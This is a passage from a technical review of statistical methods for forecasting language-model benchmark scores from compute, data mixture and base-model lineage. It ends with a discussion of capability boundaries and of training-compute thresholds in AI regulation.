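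Maia Polo and colleagues also calculate how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens to maximise a skill. For instruction following, the optimum for each of the three largest budgets in their table is exactly 15 trillion tokens, probably because they set a limit to keep predictions within the range of the data. They report that the best division is the same for every family, but this follows from the shared slopes. A developer could rely on the result only if the slopes are causal, and families that train their larger models on different data from their smaller ones would distort the slopes.

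The strongest reason to doubt that model families share a slope is that their fitted slopes differ. Ruan and colleagues' family lines had slopes from 0.13 to 0.58, and Ho and colleagues' estimates differed even across three generations of Llama. Some of this variation is due to noise or differences in test difficulty, but a forecast based on one small model cannot adjust for the rest.

#### Treating family efficiency as random

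In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) keep nearly the same equation for skills but estimate it differently. They object that Ruan and colleagues' method is hard to interpret and predicts poorly because it needs a separate coefficient for each pair of family and benchmark. They also criticize Sloth, which shares several authors with the new paper, for lacking a proof that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate.

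Sloth estimates a separate set of intercepts for each family, so every new family adds unknowns along with data. Cai and colleagues instead treat a family's intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution:

α_f ~ Normal(0, Σ)

They estimate only the distribution's covariance matrix, Σ, which keeps the number of unknowns fixed. In the model, scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Each skill must have at least one "anchor" benchmark that measures only that skill, so that the skills have a definite meaning. The researchers prove that, under these and some technical conditions, the estimates converge on the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. The method also gives prediction intervals for untested models.

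The proof assumes that the model is correct, including that the distribution of α_f does not depend on N or D. Families with efficient recipes must therefore not tend to train larger models or use more data. This is again a form of exchangeability between families, which Sloth's separate intercepts do not require. In the earlier example of families A and B, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the pooled slope is 12.7. A simple linear model with random intercepts gives 10.9 if the analyst assumes as much scatter within families as between them. The bias shrinks when families have many models, because comparisons within families then carry more weight.

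Another assumption is that a model's benchmark scores vary independently once its family, size and data are known. But if a developer gives one member of a family extra mathematics training, that model's scores on several tests will rise together. The prediction intervals would then tend to be too narrow.

#### Separating size from skill and from measurement error

Kearns criticises observational fits on the grounds of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Standard factor models ignore model size, so their dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for it. Kearns says the main component found by Ruan and colleagues has the same problem. It also treats every difference in the input scores as real, including differences caused by wrong answer keys, contamination or luck.

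In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and each benchmark has its own error term. If a language model does unusually well on one benchmark and no better than expected on related ones, Kearns's model can attribute the excess to that benchmark instead of raising the capability estimate. Kearns fitted it to BIG-Bench Hard results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It gave a more parsimonious fit than the factor models, and its capability estimates were better than the observational scaling law at predicting scores on tasks not used in the fit.

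If larger models also tend to have better data, the estimated effect of size on capability includes the effect of the data, even after accounting for measurement error. Contamination can also look like a real skill rather than measurement error if it raises scores on many related tests at once.

### Putting the training data into the equation

Some developers publish what their models trained on, and an analyst can then measure one of the main differences between recipes. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, started from the usual law with separate terms for parameters and data. They then let each type of text change how quickly more data reduce the loss on a benchmark:

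L = L_∞ + A / N^α + (B / D^β) × Π_k (u_k × D)^(−γ_k × u_k)

L_∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. u_k is the share of tokens from domain k, so u_k × D is the number of tokens from that domain. Π_k is the product of the factors for all domains. A positive γ_k means tokens from domain k help more than average on that benchmark. If every γ_k is zero, the product equals 1 and the formula reduces to the usual law.

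Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens, 1% of which are mathematics. For the programming test HumanEval, the estimated γ for mathematics is 1.34, so the mathematics multiplies the data term by (10^10)^(−0.0134), or about 0.73, which is a 27% reduction. This reduction is in a transformed loss, because the researchers first converted all results to ranks and placed the ranks on a normal curve.

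The study covers 52 models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, eight types of text and 11 benchmarks. Thirty of the models come from DataDecide, a project that trained models on altered versions of a dataset, for example with the code removed. These controlled changes to the data make the DataDecide models especially useful for estimating γ.

Adding data composition raised the cross-validated R² from 0.41 to 0.92 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.88 on MBPP, both programming tests. But Hamidieh and colleagues held out random fifths of the models, so the fit usually still included close relatives of a held-out DataDecide model. Holding out whole families would test more directly whether the coefficients apply to a new developer's models.

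A second version of the law adds terms for pairs of domains. A helpful pair acts like extra training tokens, but only if both domains are present. The largest positive effects came from pairing code with science and code with mathematics. The researchers checked whether similar text explained these effects and found that both pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.31, while web text and books had 0.50 and showed no such effect. The pair terms raised the median R² only from 0.906 to 0.912, so most of the improvement came from the simpler version.

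#### A partial causal test

Hamidieh and colleagues write that their coefficients "should be understood as associations" because the data are observational. To test whether the coefficients could still guide decisions, they trained new models on mixtures that the simpler version predicted would be best or worst for three benchmarks. A third, balanced mixture gave every domain equal weight. The table shows each model's loss, measured as the bits per byte needed to encode the correct answers. Lower is better.

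| Benchmark and model size | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 30M parameters | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K, 30M | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| IFEval, 30M | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval, 150M | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K, 150M | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval, 150M | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six cases. This is causal evidence, because the researchers set the mixtures and kept model size and token count the same. But the balanced mixture beat the predicted best one on IFEval at the smaller size, and the predicted worst mixture beat the balanced one on GSM8K at the larger size. The experiment supports the general direction of the predictions more than the individual coefficients. The prediction that code and mathematics help with programming succeeded most clearly, but it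 was also the least surprising.

The models were tiny, and 55% of the original 52 solved no HumanEval problems, so the researchers switched from accuracy to loss, measured in bits per byte. Lower loss was only moderately correlated with higher HumanEval scores (a rank correlation of −0.54). A data mixture that lowers loss in a model with 150 million parameters may therefore do less for a large model's scores.

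The range of published mixtures also limits what the model can estimate. Two directions account for 95% of the variation in the mixtures, even though there are eight domains. Shares of books, science and legal text tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to estimate separately. The fitting method keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support larger ones, and this partly determines how much of the combined effect it assigns to each of these domains. Mathematics never exceeds a few per cent of any original mixture, so a mixture with a lot of mathematics lies far outside the range of the fit.

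Controlling for data composition also leaves the effect of scale uncertain. Larger models in the sample tend to be trained on more tokens (a correlation of 0.62), and the estimates of α and β can trade off against each other. The best value of β varies tenfold across fits of nearly equal quality. The composition coefficients are more stable because data mixture is only weakly related to model size in this sample. The method is therefore more informative about which data to add than about what ten times the compute would achieve.

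### Comparing models with the same base

Developers and hobbyists fine-tune popular base models in thousands of ways. All versions of one base share its architecture, pretraining data and pretraining compute, including details that the developer never published. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses this shared background to study how one skill affects another.

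Some analyses treat the base model as a confounder because a strong base can raise two skills at once. Suppose versions of one base score around 50% on BIG-Bench Hard and 20% on MATH Level 5, while versions of another score around 60% and 40%. Pooling all these versions creates a strong correlation between scores on the two tests even if, within each base, improving one score never changes the other.

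The method assumes that, for every base model b, the skills follow linear causal equations:

z_i = Σ_j w_ji(b) × z_j + ε_i

Here z_i is a skill, the sum runs over the skills that directly influence it, and ε_i is an independent source of variation, such as the choice of fine-tuning data. The weight w is the strength of each influence and can differ between base models. The method also assumes that benchmark scores are linear mixtures of the skills, and that the mixture is the same for every base model.

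The algorithm applies independent component analysis to each base model's set of versions, looking for statistically independent sources behind the scores. This analysis does not identify which source corresponds to which skill, so the algorithm tries every possible order of the sources and keeps the one that makes the link between benchmarks and skills most consistent across base models. Because of this comparison, the method requires several base models as well as many versions of each.

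Jin and colleagues took more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They applied the method to versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and found three skills in a chain:

general reasoning → instruction following → advanced mathematics

General reasoning corresponds mainly to BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, instruction following to IFEval, and advanced mathematics to MATH Level 5. An arrow means that changing the earlier skill should change the later one.

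The researchers tested the second arrow by fine-tuning three of the base models on about 500 IFEval examples. Scores on MATH Level 5 rose noticeably, as the graph predicts. Jin and colleagues point out that some apparent gains in mathematics after post-training may therefore come from following instructions better. For instance, a model may lose marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format, and training on instructions could recover them.

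The first arrow is less certain. Adding versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B turned the first skill into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two skills stayed much the same. The names of the skills are also partly interpretive. Even if all the assumptions hold, several causal models fit the data equally well, because one skill can include part of another without changing the predictions.

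The independence assumption could easily fail. If people who collect good instruction data also tend to collect good mathematics data, the two skills will rise together without either causing the other. The base model cannot account for this correlation, since it arises during fine-tuning.

Comparing versions of a single base model, such as Llama 3 8B, removes all confounding from pretraining, but it cannot show what a larger pretraining run would have added because pretraining compute does not vary. The researchers separately fitted an S-shaped curve in compute to BIG-Bench Hard scores across base models and concluded that pretraining largely determines general reasoning. Because that curve compares different base models, it has the same confounding as other cross-model plots.

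### What each method needs, and why unpublished data limit them all

| Method | What it adjusts for | Models it needs | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Constant differences between large developers and between periods | Several per developer, at different levels of compute | A developer's larger models do not have better recipes |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Constant differences between families in each skill | One from the target family, plus many other families | Every family has the same slopes |
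| Cai and colleagues | The same differences, treated as random | A few per family, but many families | Efficient families do not tend to be larger or use more data |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Shares of eight types of pretraining text | No minimum per family, but published mixtures | Other parts of the recipe do not vary with the mixture |
| Jin and colleagues | Everything the base model fixes | Many fine-tuned versions of each of several bases | Fine-tuning changes skills through independent sources |

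Only the methods of Mertens et al., Maia Polo et al. and Cai et al. estimate how scores depend on scale in a form that could guide a larger training run. All three use an intercept to account for unpublished data mixtures. This works if a developer uses the same mixture for every model that shares the intercept. If the developer includes a larger share of mathematics or code in the training data for its larger models, the slope includes part of the resulting improvement, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

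Hamidieh and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the mixture, but only for developers that disclose it. Their sample excludes all closed models, all models with more than 20 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two of the families that appear most often on cross-model plots. Jin and colleagues can ignore the pretraining mixture because it is the same for all versions of a base model, but they would need the fine-tuning data to check whether the sources of variation are independent.

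Published data mixtures would still not be enough to separate the effects of data and compute if developers always changed both together. Analysts would have no models trained on the old data with more compute, or on the new data with less. DataDecide's altered datasets are useful because they supply some of these combinations, though only for models with up to a billion parameters.

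## Fitting the best attainable score instead of the average

The curves so far show a typical model's score at a given level of compute or capability. A developer planning to post-train a base model may care more about how high a score good post-training can reach. Public leaderboards help to estimate this because they list many fine-tuned versions of each popular base model, all with the same pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve, which they call a capability boundary, close to the top of these versions' scores.

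### Quantile regression

Least squares puts a line through the middle of the points. Quantile regression instead finds a curve with a chosen share of the points, τ, at or below it. A τ of 0.5 gives the median and a τ of 0.98 gives the 98th percentile. The fitting procedure minimises the pinball loss, which for a single model is

τ × r if r is positive, and (1 − τ) × |r| if r is negative

where r is the model's score minus the height of the curve.

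Suppose that five models are trained with the same amount of compute and score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80, and that τ is 0.75. The table gives the loss for three possible heights of the curve.

| Height | Loss from models above | Loss from models below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 × (10 + 40) = 37.5 | 0.25 × (20 + 10) = 7.5 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 | 0.25 × (30 + 20 + 10) = 15 | 37.5 |
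| 80 | 0 | 0.25 × (60 + 50 + 40 + 30) = 45 | 45 |

The best height is 50, while least squares would give the average, 44. If the top model scored 95 instead of 80, the average would rise to 47 but the best height would stay at 50.

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.98, so a model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much loss as a model one point below it. They chose a high percentile over the maximum because the maximum depends on the number of attempts. If the scores of a base model's versions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten versions scores about 55 on average and the best of a hundred about 65. The 98th percentile is 60.5 in both cases. A single contaminated model can also set the maximum.

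### The fitted boundaries

The boundary is a logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The researchers do not allow b to be negative, so the curve cannot fall as compute rises.

They also round off the corner in the pinball loss to make it easier to minimise. With their settings, even a model two points below the curve pulls it upwards about 25% as strongly as a model far above it. More models usually lie just below the boundary than just above it, so the fitted curve is probably slightly higher than the true 98th percentile.

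The data consist of about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and about 2,000 new ones. The new evaluations follow the leaderboard's procedure and include models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families. The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 8B's training compute, and summarises how well boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones.

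| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did it hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Less well at first |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues present the boundary as a score that developers can expect to reach "with high probability" if they follow current practice. But by definition, only about 2% of models at a given level of compute score above it. A developer whose models were typical of the leaderboard would need about 34 independent attempts for an even chance of beating the boundary once. A skilled team can expect to do better, since many entries probably come from people with little time or equipment. The boundary is therefore a reasonable target for a strong team, but it overestimates the score an ordinary team should expect.

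The shape of the curve made little difference when the researchers tested their fits on the following period's models. The average loss was 0.00493 for the logistic curve, 0.00492 for a more flexible curve, and 0.00500 for a simple step function. A flat line that ignored compute had a loss of 0.00623, so the logistic curve reduced the loss by only about a fifth. However, even a perfect boundary would leave most of the loss in place, because every model below it adds a little. If models are 20 percentage points below the boundary on average, they alone contribute 0.004.

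### From one period to the next

To test whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, up to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period's models and counted how many models from the next period scored above it. If the boundary has not moved, about 2% should score above it. They compared only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so they did not extrapolate to larger models.

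The old boundary remained accurate for new models on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Too many new models exceeded it on MATH Level 5, and this also happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, mainly in the earliest comparison. The researchers then checked the boundaries against models missing from the leaderboard, including some released after it closed in March 2025. Nearly all of these models scored below the old boundaries, again with exceptions on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly at high compute.

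This test is more demanding than the random holdouts in several earlier studies, because a developer also has to predict models that do not exist yet. But most of the comparisons look only three months ahead, and the newest models in the data are from the end of 2025.

The apparent stability may also depend on how the leaderboard runs its tests. MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved, require models to write out an answer. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, which may give a model less opportunity to benefit from better reasoning. Vals AI measured 88.89% for Qwen 3.8 27B on GPQA Diamond, more than twice the GPQA boundary of 42.4% at 10^24 FLOP. The two figures are not directly comparable, because GPQA Diamond is only part of GPQA and the model's training compute is unknown. But the gap is too large to treat 42.4% as the most that a model of roughly that size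 could achieve under any test conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of official base models without instruction tuning. When they ranked these models by training compute, the model with more compute scored lower than its neighbour in roughly 27–36% of adjacent pairs, depending on the benchmark. For the post-trained boundary, the figure was about 5%. They conclude that compute predicts a base model's potential much more reliably than it predicts the model's initial score.

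Part of the difference between 5% and 27–36% must come from averaging out noise, because the upper edge of many models' scores varies less than the score of one base model, even if compute affects both equally. Practice on the benchmark tasks may also explain part of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models from different families came much closer to a common trend after equal practice on a task. Many of the fine-tuned versions on the leaderboard have probably had such practice, so their best scores depend less on whether the original developer provided it. The gains from post-training fit this explanation only in part, since they were largest on MATH Level 5 and IFEval and much smaller on MMLU-Pro.

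The researchers also fitted boundaries to principal components of the six benchmark scores, which were similar to the components Ruan and colleagues used. Only the first component's boundary clearly rose with compute, while those of the second and third were almost flat.

### Hooker's argument that scaling is slowing

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker (2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. She notes, for example, that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also found a systematic trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hooker attributes much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and chain-of-thought reasoning.

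These comparisons use parameter counts, which can be a poor guide to training compute. Llama 3 8B has about 4% as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but its long training run used nearly as much compute as Llama 2 70B's. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points out that training compute grew from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B while model size stayed the same. So when a small model scores higher than a large one, that does not show that compute has become less important.

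Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's analysis on both editions of the leaderboard. On the first edition, which Hooker used, scores had stopped improving on all six benchmarks by the third period. By then, more compute also brought little or no gain, except on MMLU. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the benchmarks were too old or badly contaminated. On MATH Level 5 in the second edition, models with more than 13 billion parameters often scored below the best small model so far. This was less common on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

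To measure the change, they fitted a boundary that depends on model size and release date:

logit(q) = α + β × x + φ(t) + g × (δ + θ × x)

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size on the boundary is β for early models and β + θ for late ones. The table gives the estimates for the earliest and latest dates in the data.

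| Benchmark | Boundary for 13B models, earliest | Boundary for 13B models, latest | Size effect, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.47 |

Adding one unit to x would raise the latest MATH Level 5 boundary only from 94% to 97%, because it is near the ceiling, but would raise the MMLU-Pro boundary from 52% to 63%. Larger models thus still have a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge. Size seems to matter more for MATH Level 5 in the last column because that column is in log-odds.

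Some of the increase from 3% to 94% at a fixed model size comes from extra training compute, so it does not measure progress at fixed compute. A model with 13 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP when trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 was, and nine times as much when trained on 18 trillion, the number used for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the increase also probably comes from training on mathematics problems. The earliest figures are rough as well, since 15% on MMLU-Pro is only five points above the score expected from guessing.

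Like Hooker, Zhang and colleagues find that compute or size alone is a poor predictor of an individual model's score, that post-training can make a large difference with little compute, and that small models can now do things that recently required much larger ones. The two differ on whether scale still limits the best models. Zhang and colleagues' results support Hooker on competition mathematics and most of the older benchmarks, but not on MMLU-Pro, where larger models have kept their lead.

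### What the boundary leaves out

Fitting the top of the distribution does not remove confounding. In the example, families A and B each gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the pooled slope is 12.7. The highest scores at the four levels of compute are 30, 50, 60 and 70, and a least-squares line through them has a slope of 13. The first score comes from family A and the other three from family B, which has the better recipe, so the slope includes B's advantage, just as the pooled slope does. A developer cannot use the slope of a capability boundary to decide whether a larger training run is worth its cost.

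The boundary also depends on how much effort people have put into each base model. In the last three months of 2024, the leaderboard received 156 versions of Llama 3 8B but only 14 of Llama 3.1-70B. If the versions are independent draws, the chance that none of them exceeds the base model's true 98th percentile is about 4% for Llama 3 8B and 75% for Llama 3.1-70B. The best version of the larger model on the leaderboard may therefore score well below what its base model could reach. The logistic curve can partly correct for this by using data from models with similar compute, but there are few of those at the high end.

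More attempts may also change the distribution of scores. People who fine-tune a popular base model can learn from earlier versions and copy what worked, and using a high percentile does not correct for this. Part of a popular base model's high boundary may therefore reflect accumulated effort. To separate that effort from the base model's own contribution, an evaluator would have to apply the same post-training methods to every base model, with a similar budget for each.

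The boundary is best understood as a record of what developers have achieved so far, since the data can't include recipes that nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute, and that their estimates would be too low if a rarely used recipe consistently did better. In their framework, an analyst would notice the change only after new models had appeared and too many in the next period exceeded the old curve, and would then fit a new one. The boundary has still been a good short-term forecast on four of the six benchmarks.

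Frequent refitting is possible on a small evaluation budget. The researchers developed a procedure that chooses which models to test, favouring those that reduce the curve's uncertainty and take few resources to evaluate, and spreading them across levels of compute. It typically recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the usual evaluation budget, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

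### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act imposes additional obligations on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a classification tied to "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since revoked it (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

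A compute threshold can miss capable models below it or catch harmless ones above it. To judge how many it misses, a regulator needs to know the capability of the best models just below 10^25 FLOP. Whether that capability comes from compute, better data or better post-training doesn't matter, so the regulator can use a capability boundary without knowing the causal effect of compute.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold separates models poorly by mathematics score. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% on MATH Level 5 with an estimated 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, while Llama 3.1-405B scored 45% with 3.8 × 10^25. The small models in Zhang and colleagues' analysis are even further below the threshold. A model with 13 billion parameters would need about 130 trillion training tokens to reach it, seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B was trained on, yet the boundary for models of that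 size has reached 94%. Among leading models, including closed ones, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that MATH Level 5 scores rose with compute.

The case for a compute threshold is stronger where the boundary has stayed the same over time and still rises with compute, as on MMLU-Pro. Leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond also rose clearly with compute. But none of these benchmarks directly measures a dangerous capability, and it is unclear whether skills such as finding software vulnerabilities behave more like MMLU-Pro or like MATH Level 5. The open models in the study were trained with only up to about 10^25 FLOP, so the boundary is least certain around the threshold.

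Fitting the 98th percentile ignores a few exceptional models. This makes the curve steadier, which suits a developer planning a budget, but a regulator may care most about the models it leaves out. If people make 1,000 versions of base models just below the threshold, about 20 will exceed the boundary, and one of them could be enough to cause harm. For a regulator, the boundary is therefore a low estimate of what the strongest model can do.

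Critics have raised the problem of changing recipes for some time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's earlier description of fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Training thresholds also leave out compute spent on answering questions, which could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A threshold that included this compute would have to depend on how people use the model. The same paper adds that the gains can level off, so a weaker model cannot always make good use of much more compute.

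A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would therefore roughly halve the number of models covered by then. It would also free developers of models like Llama 3.1-405B from the presumption, and models just below the new threshold would become steadily more capable as training recipes improved. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Act addresses both problems by adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and supplementing it with benchmarks.

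The evidence supports using a compute threshold to choose which models to examine first, but not treating models below it as safe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) takes a similar view, defending thresholds as a key regulatory tool but considering them insufficient without others, such as capability evaluations. The EU rule is compatible with this use because its presumption can be challenged and the Commission can act on models below the threshold. To find the ones that warrant action, regulators would need test results, updated every few months, on the capabilities that worry them, covering many models just under 10^25 FLOP and their fine-tuned versions.
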